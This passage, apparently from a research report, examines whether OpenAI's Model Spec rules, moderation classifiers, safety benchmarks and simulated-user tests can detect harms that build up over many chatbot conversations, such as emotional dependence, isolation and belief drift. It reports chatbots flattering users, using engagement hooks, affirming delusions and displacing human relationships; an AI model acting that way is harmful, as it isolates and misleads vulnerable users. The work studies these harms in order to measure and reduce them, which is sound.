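OpenAI's treatment of false beliefs is easier to apply. The October 2025 revision extended a root-level section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The chatbot should acknowledge what users feel without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might cause them distress. In one sample exchange, a user says television newscasters can read their thoughts. In another, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. A chatbot that confirms the first user's belief or simply lists cheap flights for the second breaks the rule in one response.

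This gives the highest authority to a per-response rule against encouraging false beliefs, which looked like the most promising remedy for belief drift. The rule works best when the belief is plainly ungrounded, as in both examples. Allan Brooks's supposed mathematical breakthrough, however, developed over three weeks, so a chatbot checking each reply would have needed to recognise when speculation about mathematics became delusion.

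A more general instruction in the same version may also help with the self-reinforcement that *The Dynamics of Delusion* found in chatbots. The chatbot shouldn't let less authoritative material, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-level principles. But the instruction covers only the interpretation of rules, so a chatbot could interpret the rule on delusions correctly and still treat an idea as well founded because it had praised that idea the day before.

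Some rules that make sense for a single conversation may work against limits on prolonged use. In discussions of mental health, OpenAI wants the chatbot to encourage users to seek additional support when appropriate, but never to change the subject or end the conversation. This prevents the chatbot from abandoning someone in acute distress, but it also lets someone who comes back every night keep talking for as long as they want. The chatbot can still suggest calling a friend, so the rules don't contradict each other, but any firm limit on the length of these conversations would have to be built into the product.

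### The commitment on time spent

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the "No other objectives" section of its model specification expresses its intention to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The October 2025 version of that section forbids the model from pursuing revenue or upselling. In its example, a user with little money asks about a paid plan, and a reply that pushes the upgrade is a violation. The section doesn't mention time on site, although OpenAI presents the section's list of forbidden goals as incomplete.

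One of the two commitments is easier to check than the other. An unjustified sales pitch is visible in a single reply, but a reply designed to bring the student back tomorrow may look exactly like one designed to comfort her, and even her full history might not distinguish them. Evidence of such a breach would have to come from inside the company, such as the targets it used in training or its stated reasons for choosing one version of a model over another. OpenAI accepts that commitments of this kind go beyond behaviour anyone can measure directly.

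Keeping this commitment would remove one of the commercial incentives that Anderson and colleagues worry about. But the commitment depends on what counts as "non-beneficial". An hour with the chatbot might help the student finish an essay or replace an evening with her flatmate, and the usage figures would be the same in either case.

### Additional rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to the release notes, the model should refuse to take part in violent or sexualised immersive role-play, dangerous activities, or efforts to conceal harm. A reviewer could find most such breaches in one response, or at least one conversation. An August 2026 revision clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. In the October 2026 version, 日本時事新聞 reports, the principles for teenagers became part of the section on minimising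 harm and apply in addition to the rules for everyone.

Under the principle most relevant to gradual harm, the model should respond to a credible risk by favouring prevention and early intervention and encouraging the teenager to involve a parent, guardian or other trusted adult. It should also make clear that AI can't replace real-world care.

Every rule based on conversations alone can miss what a user doesn't mention. Involving an adult partly avoids this limit, because a parent may know that a teenager has stopped sleeping properly or no longer goes to football even if neither appears in the chat history. The chatbot doesn't have to work out how serious the problem is before suggesting that the teenager talk to someone. But it makes this suggestion only when there is a credible risk, and a teenager who slowly withdraws without any crisis may never say anything that reveals that risk.

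### Memory and agency in the 2026 version

The October 2026 revision reorganised the document around five values, two of which are relevant to harm that emerges over many interactions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises "human agency" as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and "care" as including attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI presents the values partly as a way to handle the tension between immediate instructions and long-term goals.

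The substance of the 2025 rule on real-world ties remains, under the topic of human agency. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should encourage users' involvement with the people around them, as far as this fits the users' goals, and should not become a substitute for human relationships. The newspaper's report doesn't give the passage's level of authority. The level matters because a root rule would still bind every companion app built on the models, while an app's developer could switch off a rule at any of the lowest three of the five levels.

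A new principle addresses loss of skill. If a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to develop, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. In the 2025 version's example of a maths tutor, the pupil got to practise only because the developer had told the model not to give away solutions. The new principle applies without a developer's instruction, provided the user has stated the goal. OpenAI also warns the model against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

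Suppose the student says she wants to get better at statistics, then asks for a finished answer to a problem. The model should offer her the choice. If she takes the finished answer every time for twelve weeks, she may learn very little, even though every response followed the principle. Whether this is a harm depends on whether her choice each evening or her original goal should count for more, and the principle favours the choice.

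The clearest history-dependent rule in the new version covers a user who once asked the chatbot not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. Going straight to the order is a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and so is refusing outright, which gives that request too much weight. The recommended reply is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Without the earlier request, the chatbot would presumably not need to ask.

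This example shows that a specification can contain a rule under which an earlier conversation affects whether a response is acceptable. But the rule applies only if the user has already named the problem, which people often do with sweets but rarely with dependence on a chatbot. The recommended question also concerns only the present order, so the example gives the model no reason to treat a user's fortieth deliberate exception differently from the first.

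A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", sets general rules for how the model should use memories and past conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, reports that the model shouldn't use information merely because it is available, but should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is outdated or misunderstood. The model also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and preferences it has inferred may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher authority.

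These limits protect users from a chatbot's wrong guesses about them, but they also make it harder for the chatbot to act on a pattern. When the student asks for help planning another evening at home, her request is explicit, but the chatbot can only infer from scattered remarks that she is withdrawing from her friends. KIberblick reports that in unclear or sensitive cases the model should state its assumption or ask a question. A chatbot that had the relevant memories could therefore mention that she has stayed in a lot this month and ask whether she is happy with that. This response is much milder than the threshold model's blocking rule and does less damage if the inference is wrong.

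The revision places tighter limits on using a user's history to decide what they want to hear. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks would please them. A history of enthusiastic messages about a theory is therefore no reason for the model to start agreeing with it. However, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, including a heading on warmth. The model can now adapt its style more freely, and style is the quality of a reply that is hardest to judge with per-response rules.

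The table sets out the main rules. A "pattern" here is something that develops across conversations.

| Rule and version | What it judges | What the model must know | Could one response show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship that undermines human contact (October 2025) | Pattern | How the user's other relationships are changing | Only in blatant cases |
| No escalation of emotional closeness on the chatbot's initiative (October 2025) | Response | The current conversation | Yes |
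| No encouragement of delusions or mania (October 2025) | Response | Signs in the current conversation | Yes |
| No optimising for non-beneficial time on site (as described in March 2026) | The company's aims | Nothing, since the commitment binds OpenAI | No |
| Encourage teenagers at risk to involve trusted adults (December 2025) | Response or conversation | The user's age and signs of risk | Yes, if the signs are clear |
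| Take account of a user's earlier request, as with the lava cake (October 2026) | Response and history | The earlier request | Only together with that request |
| Offer a choice when a task conflicts with learning a skill (October 2026) | Response and stated goal | What the user wants to learn | Only if the goal is known |
| Do not become a substitute for human relationships (October 2026) | Pattern | The user's life outside the chat | Only in blatant cases |

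### Noticing what the rules describe

OpenAI's specification addresses longitudinal harm through rules on dependence, displacement, false beliefs and, since October 2026, loss of skill. But its rules on patterns require the model to detect things it often can't observe.

The model may not see all of even a single conversation. According to the 2025 version, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. This is sensible for answering the latest question, but gradual change is easiest to see by comparing new messages with old ones, which are the most likely to be cut. Memory may not replace them. A note that the student has quarrelled with her flatmate is useful for tomorrow's advice, but it doesn't record how many evenings she has spent alone since.

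When the model lacks information about a user, OpenAI wants it to assume that the user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person. In a passage on intellectual freedom, OpenAI also warns against avoiding topics in ways that, at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. This second instruction makes the model consider the combined effect of many responses, but across users, not over time. The same is true of any rule that tells a model to imagine everyone who might send a message and choose the best answer for the whole group.

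Such a rule would miss how often each person writes. Suppose that in one month 100 people each tell a chatbot once that they feel lonely tonight, while five other people each say so 30 times. The five are less than a twentieth of the users but send 150 of the 250 messages. If the model imagines the people who might be writing, it will choose an answer that suits someone having one bad evening, but if it imagines the messages, it will choose one that suits someone who writes every night. Either way, it gives everybody the same answer because the message doesn't reveal which group the sender belongs to.

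In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI recognises that some harms are hard to address through a model's behaviour. It gives spam and scams as examples, because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards, and leaves these mainly to other parts of its system. Whether a model displaces a user's friends also depends largely on what happens after a reply, yet OpenAI addresses its section on real-world ties to the model.

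### What a written rule can still achieve

Such rules are arguably still worth writing. A rule against becoming a substitute for human relationships gives OpenAI's staff a standard, even when the model can't apply it during a conversation. If researchers examined three months of a user's history and found that the chatbot had steadily replaced her friends, they could call this a failure without having to find a bad reply. They could then add per-response rules as proxies, like the existing ban on escalating emotional closeness.

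OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. A model that understood why isolation is bad might suggest seeing a friend in conversations that no example covers. Better judgement would also help with remarks that only hint at a problem, but not when two users send the same message and the model has no information that distinguishes them.

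The same applies to a specification based on character. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's principles, which it describes as rules of action, with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. A good friend notices the student's withdrawal without consulting a rule, because they remember the previous evenings and were there when she didn't turn up. A chatbot of excellent character that lacked this information would still give her the kind reply it gave on the first night.

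A model that notices a pattern still has to decide how far to intervene. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, OpenAI criticises both models that optimise for immediate approval and models that privately decide what a person "really" wants. It says the model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and help them reflect when appropriate, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI's example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email.

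This is a sensible response to the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe, that neither a person's initial preferences nor their final ones are a safe guide. It gives the present user better information and lets them decide. But the approach is easier to apply to an email than to three months of conversation. Most people can foresee why an angry email might be a mistake, whereas a chatbot has no reliable evidence about whether this particular student will regret having talked to it so often. It can raise the possibility, but if she says she is happy, the passage gives it little reason to do more.

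Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations favor the same answer, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. This criticism applies less to the lava cake example, because the two most obvious replies are both violations. Readers would learn far more about OpenAI's position from a comparable example about emotional support than from another general statement that the model should support human relationships.

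### Intended and actual behaviour

A specification's wording is evidence of what a company wants, but only weak evidence of what its chatbots do. OpenAI states in the 2025 version of its specification that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and KIberblick quotes the same admission from the October 2026 version. Some of the gap is deliberate, because OpenAI says it usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead.

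OpenAI also gives reasons unrelated to timing. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document, and it can never cover every situation in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new circumstances. These problems could affect any rule, but coverage is probably hardest for rules about patterns. A training example for the newscaster delusion needs one message and one reply, while a realistic example of growing dependence might need hundreds of each.

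Compliance testing doesn't close this gap, although OpenAI reports overall compliance rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The test suite uses a small number of representative examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. A model could give the recommended reply to every test message about loneliness and still become a substitute for someone's friends over three months.

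## Tests: what moderation classifiers and safety benchmarks measure

Developers check chatbots' behavior mainly with moderation classifiers, which score messages while people use a product, and benchmarks, which grade a model's replies to a prepared set of messages. Both can cover far more text than human reviewers could read. Whether they can detect a harm that emerges only across many interactions depends on how much of the history they receive and what their designers built them to find.

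### How a moderation classifier works

OpenAI's *Moderation* explains how developers can use the company's free moderation classifier. The classifier has access only to what the developer sends, which can be text, an image or both. A developer who requests scores along with a newly generated response gets one set for the model's input and another for its output.

The classifier gives the input a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. The categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subdivisions such as instructions for self-harm. None covers emotional dependence, isolation or false beliefs. Each score is the classifier's confidence that the input contains that kind of material. It does not measure how serious the material is or how likely it is to harm anyone.

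The classifier flags content that scores above a threshold. In OpenAI's example, it flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. The flag doesn't block anything by itself, so the developer's application has to hide the message, send it to a human reviewer or take action against the account. OpenAI advises against blocking automatically, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can also trigger a flag.

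Suppose a classifier like this scores every message between the student and her chatbot. In week one, she writes that her flatmate has invited her out but she is tired, and the chatbot replies that a quiet night might do her good. In week three, she has skipped another dinner, and it tells her she doesn't owe anyone an explanation. In week five, she finds it easier to tell the chatbot about her day than to tell her friends, and it says it is happy to listen. In week seven, her friends' group chat is making her anxious, and it explains how to mute notifications. By week ten, nobody has invited her anywhere for a while, and it suggests a film for the evening. The highest score for any of these messages might be 0.02, because none contains anything violent, sexual, hateful or illegal. Someone who read the five exchanges together would see that she was withdrawing from her friends and that the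 chatbot was making it easier.

To detect this pattern, the classifier would need both a category for withdrawal from friends and an input that includes all five exchanges. If the developer put all five into one request without adding the category, the scores would still be low, because no existing category describes that harm. Even with the category, a classifier that scored one message at a time should give a question about muting notifications a low score, since most people who ask it are not withdrawing from anyone.

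The classifier's accuracy varies even within its 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score that combines how many harmful items the classifier finds with how many of its flags are correct. Scores range from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI also tested the classifier on public collections of tweets, Reddit comments and posts from the far-right forum Stormfront. Such collections consist largely of separate posts, so good results on them are little evidence of how well the classifier handles long conversations.

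### OpenAI's evaluation of emotional reliance

OpenAI does test its own models for emotional reliance, a harm that the classifier's categories omit. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI prepared with more than 170 clinicians. For each sensitive topic, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad responses. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

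This definition describes a person's life over time. What OpenAI measured, however, was the share of the model's responses that fell short of the guide. It estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in real use by 65% in conversations about psychosis and mania, by 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. For emotional reliance it used three methods:

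| Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real use | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 97% compliant, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' grading of difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 42% fewer undesired responses |

The results all show improvement, but their sizes aren't comparable. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models did the automated grading, and OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The 50% is therefore not a typical compliance rate. Calculated from the unrounded scores, failures fell by 95%, far more than the clinicians found, but the clinicians compared the update with a different model. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of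 their judgements across the three topics, so a precise figure such as 97% depends partly on whose standard the grader applies.

The evaluation is good evidence that OpenAI can change a model's response once reliance is visible. In its published example, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the chatbot replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace it. The student who asks for a film recommendation has shown no such sign of reliance. A fall in unsatisfactory responses also doesn't mean that fewer users are attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated how many users are attached but did not say whether that number had changed.

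OpenAI also reported that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. This is an improvement, because safeguards have tended to weaken as conversations grow longer. But the result appears under suicide and self-harm, and its graph covers conversations in which users ask for instructions. Such instructions are equally harmful at any point in a conversation, and a reviewer could recognise them in any reply. OpenAI gave no equivalent figure for emotional reliance.

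OpenAI has since added longer tests. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August 2026 version, describes tests in which simulated users hold extended conversations about emotional reliance and adapt their messages to the model's replies. OpenAI grades every reply in these conversations, but only the last one in its standard tests. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 96.1% of its replies, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not report the difference as statistically significant.

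OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using conversations in which typically no single message reveals that the user intends harm, although the wider conversation can. OpenAI also ran the test with warning signs collected from several conversations, and reports significant gains over the previous model. Unlike most others, this test is history-dependent. But it covers only self-harm and violence, where the model has to uncover an intention the user already has, and the student has no hidden intention to uncover.

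### EUDAIMONIA and the use of proxies

Researchers who cannot test for dependence directly can test for chatbot behaviour that might cause it. *EUDAIMONIA* does this using the Social AI Design Code, a set of principles its developers wrote after consulting psychologists and safety staff at AI companies. Under the code, chatbots should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong conversations for their own sake. The benchmark turns these principles into nine requirements. For instance, a chatbot should not invent a body or a daily routine, flatter the user without being asked, or present itself as a replacement for human company.

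The researchers included only requirements that someone can judge from a single response. They left out others in the code, such as supporting users' own time limits, because these concern the wider product or long-term use.

The benchmark consists of 969 opening messages based on real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers kept 322 as users wrote them and had language models rewrite others to make them more likely to provoke a violation. Each message comes with the requirements it might lead a model to break, which makes 3,147 checks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judges the replies.

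Of the models released in September 2026, Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 28.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash about a third. The researchers selected messages that tend to cause violations, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, failed 67.3% of the checks, so a company can evidently make rapid progress on rules of this kind. But progress was uneven, and Grok-4.7 still failed 53.1% of the checks on whether it tells users who treat it as a person that it is an AI.

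In the 229 longer conversations, where the original chatbot's first violation came after the opening reply, the rates were higher: 20.1% for Grok-4.7 and 24.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, since a model fails a check if any of its several replies breaks the requirement. The ranking of models stayed broadly similar, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to eleventh and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to fourteenth. Both Claude models flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in these conversations. The opening reply is therefore a fair guide to how most models, though not all, behave in conversations of at least up to five turns.

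The requirement most relevant to emotional dependence forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. It is one of the hardest to test automatically. When the researchers reworded messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on engagement hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons. GPT-5.4, as an alternative judge, found hooks in 79.3% of the replies, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49.3% of the same replies. Human annotators agreed on 19 of 20 examples, which suggests that the rule may be clearer to people than to automated judges.

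The researchers call the behaviours precursors of harm and don't claim that one violation harms a user. They acknowledge that measuring the harm itself would require observing people over time. Their evidence linking the behaviours to harm comes from a few court cases and from research on human relationships, which finds that flattery, agreement and self-disclosure increase liking. This evidence makes the behaviours plausible proxies for harm. But a model with no violations could still keep the student at home if the cause is a chatbot's steady availability and good advice.

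### Detecting escalation without toxic words

In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) try to build a more sensitive detector, called GAUGE. A language model writes a reply in tokens, usually words or parts of words, and before choosing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. GAUGE uses these probabilities instead of the finished text.

At each token, GAUGE records how likely the model was to write each word in a list of emotional words. It averages these values over the reply to get an emotional profile. The researchers had used dialogues labelled safe or harmful to work out which profile tends to accompany harm. GAUGE scores a new reply by how closely its profile matches that pattern, so a reply could get a high score without containing any alarming words.

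Park and colleagues tested GAUGE on dialogues whose harm mostly depends on context. They compared it with ToxicBERT and HateBERT, which detect toxic and abusive language, and with Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a random harmful dialogue a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of harmful dialogues a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

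| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicBERT | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| HateBERT | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| GAUGE, best version | 0.67 | 0.64 |

GAUGE ranked the dialogues best, but it would still put about a third of pairs in the wrong order. Its F1 is almost the same as HateBERT's, even though HateBERT's ranking was hardly better than chance. If harmful dialogues are common, a classifier can get a respectable F1 by flagging nearly everything.

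In a second test, with 299 prompts unsuitable for children, GAUGE let through 6% and Llama Guard 3 let through 97%. Comparing the two fairly also requires their rates of false alarms on harmless prompts, because a filter that blocked every message would have let through none of the 299.

GAUGE calculates a trajectory from the first token of a single reply to the last, a span of seconds, although Park and colleagues describe it as following the trajectory of a conversation. It could warn that a reply is steering a conversation in a harmful direction, but it keeps no record from one week to the next. They also acknowledge that it may give a high score to a supportive sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless", because the sentence contains a word associated with distress. The student's exchanges raise the opposite problem, because most of them are cheerful and may therefore score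 low.

### What a test has to preserve

Dutta and Kandala (2026), in *Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence*, argue that some tests could not certify safety over time even with a perfect grader. Let τ be a complete history, and let S(τ) be its safety status, for example safe or unsafe. A test usually keeps only a summary of the history, φ(τ), such as an average score or the last reply. Now suppose that two histories, τ and τ′, have the same summary but differ in safety:

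φ(τ) = φ(τ′), but S(τ) ≠ S(τ′)

A grader that receives only the summary has the same information about both histories, so it must give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Choosing verdicts at random doesn't help, because the probability of each verdict would still be the same for both. A larger sample or a more capable grader doesn't help either, because the summary no longer contains the difference between the histories.

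Dutta and Kandala illustrate this with two chatbots that support people in crisis. They receive the same average rating, mention crisis services equally often, and have users with the same symptoms at the end. One chatbot directs users to help at the first sign of danger, while the other does so only after several replies that make things worse. A test that ignores the order of events can't distinguish them.

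The same argument applies to OpenAI's figure of 96.1% compliant replies. If conversations were 25 replies long, roughly this figure could result from one bad reply in every conversation, or from every reply being bad in about 4% of conversations. The second pattern would be much more dangerous to a few users, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which pattern OpenAI's model has.

The information a test must preserve depends on the harm. In the threshold model, harm depends only on the replies' total influence, so their order doesn't matter. If each reply has an influence of 0.02, the total is 2 after 100 replies and 20 after 1,000, which is twice the threshold of 10. The average is 0.02 in both cases, so a test that reports only the average would miss the harm, but one that also reported the number of replies would detect it. With belief drift, the effect of a reply depends on what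 the user already believes, so a test would also have to preserve the order of the replies.

Dutta and Kandala's own data show that a test can be useful even if it ignores the order of turns. They used transcripts of 131 sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Experts had rated 110 of the sessions as high quality and 21 as low. A per-turn score, the share of the therapist's turns that were questions or reflections, identified 19 of the 21 poor sessions but also wrongly flagged 55 of the good ones. A measure of whether the client's resistance grew between the first and second halves of the session identified only 7 poor sessions and wrongly flagged 13 good ones. Using both measures together identified no more poor sessions than the per-turn score alone.

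This result is encouraging for per-response proxies, but the comparison favoured them because questions and reflections are central to what the experts consider good motivational interviewing. The therapists were also human. The resistance measure did help explain some failures. In one session, a therapist told a client with asthma to get rid of a dog they had owned for twelve years, and the client responded with four consecutive statements of resistance. The per-turn score correctly marked the session as poor but did not capture that sequence.

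Dutta and Kandala would have developers keep using short tests, but they propose that every evaluation state what it claims, what period it covers, what evidence it keeps, and which stronger claims it can't support. Under this standard, OpenAI could say that GPT-5 responded well in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, but it could not use that figure to claim that ChatGPT doesn't make people dependent.

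### What even a full transcript leaves out

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) argues from clinical experience that a test could keep every message in order and still not show what happened to the user. Morrin et al. agree that the whole dialogue should be the unit of evaluation. Many multi-turn tests stop at about five turns, and OpenAI's self-harm test ran to 40, but the harmful conversations that clinicians hear about often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin et al. want researchers to check short tests against such cases and to report when warning signs first appear and how they develop.

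They add that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. Some of the psychiatric patients at highest risk say the least, and some whose speech is disorganised and detached from reality pose no danger to anyone. A person's condition can also deteriorate without any unsafe text, through lost sleep, compulsive use or withdrawal from other people.

Morrin and co-authors therefore propose assessing people as well as messages. After a short conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. They could then follow up on sleep and behaviour. For severe cases, the group suggests that patients donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records.

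The article is an argument, not a study, so it provides no evidence of how often transcripts mislead. Its proposed questions also suit some harms better than others. Certainty about a false belief can change within an hour, and a questionnaire can detect that. The student's friendships change over months, and if long-term emotional harm works as Ifländer and colleagues describe, she may judge the change poorly.

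### What simulated users can and cannot show

Developers might argue that long tests no longer require people, since a language model can play the user for hundreds of turns at very little cost. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) applied this approach on a large scale. They used a model to turn 18 reported cases of serious harm, including addiction, psychosis and suicide, into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. Four chatbots then took part in 8,640 conversations averaging about 18 exchanges each. Of the replies an automated judge graded, it classified 37% as making harm more likely.

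No ethics board would let researchers put thousands of real people through such scenarios. Simulations also let developers test several chatbots with the same difficult user and see which ones begin to flatter, forget earlier warnings or give in to pressure. These tendencies are properties of the model, and a simulated user can reveal them well.

But a test that uses long conversations doesn't necessarily measure long-term harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues applied a per-response rule to long conversations by withholding the conversation history from the judge, so that it would assess each reply independently. They also wrote the users' messages to follow clinical stages, from early symptoms to crisis, so the simulated users got worse whatever the chatbot replied. The study can therefore identify bad responses to a person in decline, but it can't show whether a chatbot caused the decline.

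OpenAI's simulated users react to the chatbot instead of following a fixed script. Their reactions still come from a language model instructed to be difficult, so a developer has to assume that real people would react similarly. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests with simulated users, the new model's compliance with self-harm policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The simulation may have been unrealistic, or the trial may have missed a rare problem. OpenAI was still investigating the discrepancy when it released the model.

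Stamatis and Hull (2026) make a similar criticism of safety tests for mental health chatbots, which mostly use small sets of simulated messages that may or may not resemble what real users write. They supplemented such tests with an audit of more than 20,000 real conversations. They work for the company whose chatbot they audited, so they had an interest in the outcome, but any developer with access to its own logs could repeat the audit.

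Making simulated users' language more realistic would still leave out most of what matters for dependence. A simulated student has no flatmate, loses no sleep, and doesn't miss the chatbot when the test ends. If she writes in week ten that she has stopped seeing her friends, the language model is only predicting what such a person would write. Developers could improve the prediction by fitting simulated users to records of how real people's friendships and habits changed over months with different chatbots, but they would first have to collect those records.

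## Methods from epidemiology: cumulative exposure and dose-response

Epidemiologists have long studied harms that no single event explains. Nobody can identify the cigarette that gave a smoker lung cancer, but researchers can estimate how much a history of smoking raises the risk by reducing that history to a dose and comparing people whose doses differ. Chatbot researchers could do the same, although the methods depend on assumptions that sometimes fail even for smoke and industrial gases.

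### Adding up exposure

Cumulative exposure is the intensity of an exposure added up over time. The best-known example is the pack-year, which means smoking a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year. Smoking 40 cigarettes a day for six months or ten a day for two years also adds up to one pack-year (*Global, regional, and national burden of cancers attributable to tobacco smoking*).

For lung cancer, it is a mistake to treat smoking histories with the same number of pack-years as equivalent. Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, describes a simple model in which a smoker's extra risk is proportional to the number of packs a day multiplied by the fourth power of the years of smoking. Half a pack a day for 40 years and two packs a day for ten years both come to 20 pack-years. But the model gives 0.5 × 40⁴ = 1,280,000 for the first and 2 × 10⁴ = 20,000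 for the second, so the lighter smoker's extra risk is 64 times as high.

*Risk of lung cancer in relation to various metrics of smoking history*, a study from Montreal, defends pack-years as simple, powerful and perfectly adequate for some purposes. The running total in the threshold model is the same kind of measure. It would give the same score to a student who talked to a chatbot all day for a week before her exams and to one who talked to it a little every evening for months, even though one history could be far more harmful than the other.

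### Delay and decay

Latency is the delay between an exposure and its effect. In Peto's model, smoking has a trivial effect on lung cancer for the first decade and a substantial one after 40 years, so a five-year study of new smokers would have found almost nothing. A month-long study of chatbot use could miss a slow harm in the same way. The risk also lasts after someone stops smoking. It stops rising but stays roughly constant for more than ten years.

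To allow for timing, researchers can multiply each past dose by a weight that depends on how long ago it occurred, then add up the results. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) reviews studies that applied this approach to medicines. Doses of flurazepam, a sedative that can cause falls, had no effect on the current risk if they were taken more than ten days earlier. Recent doses of glucocorticoids, taken for rheumatoid arthritis, had the greatest effect on the risk of infection, but doses from two and a half years earlier still affected it.

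The researchers in these studies estimated the weights from the data instead of choosing them in advance. Such a model fitted better than conventional ones in ten of the 11 studies that compared them. In two other studies, researchers fixed the weights beforehand and got a worse fit than with conventional measures. Chatbot researchers would also have to estimate the weights, since nobody knows how long a sympathetic reply keeps affecting someone. Kelly and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable when the link between exposure and outcome is weak.

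In the simplest pattern of weights, the effect of each dose shrinks by a constant proportion every day:

Sₜ = r Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ

Here sₜ is the influence of the chatbot's replies on day t, Sₜ is the accumulated influence, and r is the share that remains from one day to the next. Suppose r is 0.9 and the student receives an influence of 1 every day. The accumulated influence is 1 on the first day, 1.9 on the second and 2.71 on the third. It reaches 5.2 after a week and 9.6 after 30 days, then levels off at 10, where she loses 1 and gains 1 each day. In general, a constant daily influence s levels off at s/(1 − r).

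With a threshold of 10, she could continue for ten years without harm, even though the simple total would be about 3,650. If the daily influence were 1.2, the accumulated influence would approach 12 and pass the threshold on day 18, when the simple total would be only 21.6. Harm in this model depends on the rate of exposure, so the lifetime total is a poor guide to it.

Decay also makes per-response rules more workable. Without decay, the highest safe ceiling on each response falls towards zero as the history gets longer. With decay, a daily limit of T(1 − r), which is 1 in this example, stays safe indefinitely. If the product allowed at most 20 replies a day, a ceiling of 0.05 on each reply would be enough. The company would have to count replies within a day, but it could discard the count at the end of each day.

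The safe daily limit depends on r, which no one has measured for chatbots. If 99% of the influence remained each day, the limit would be 0.1 instead of 1. The value of r probably also varies between harms. A bad mood may be gone by morning, but friends who have stopped inviting the student may not start again when she closes the app.

### Three curves and their policies

A dose-response curve relates the dose to the size or frequency of the effect. Its shape determines which policy makes sense. Suppose 90 people use a chatbot for one hour a day and ten people use it for five. A company could cut everyone's daily use by half an hour, removing 50 hours of use a day in total, or it could cap use at three hours a day, removing 20.

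If the dose-response curve is a straight line rising from zero, the first hour of use does as much harm as the fifth. Shortening everybody's use would then prevent two and a half times as much harm as the cap. No amount of use would be entirely safe, so any limit would be a compromise between harm and benefit.

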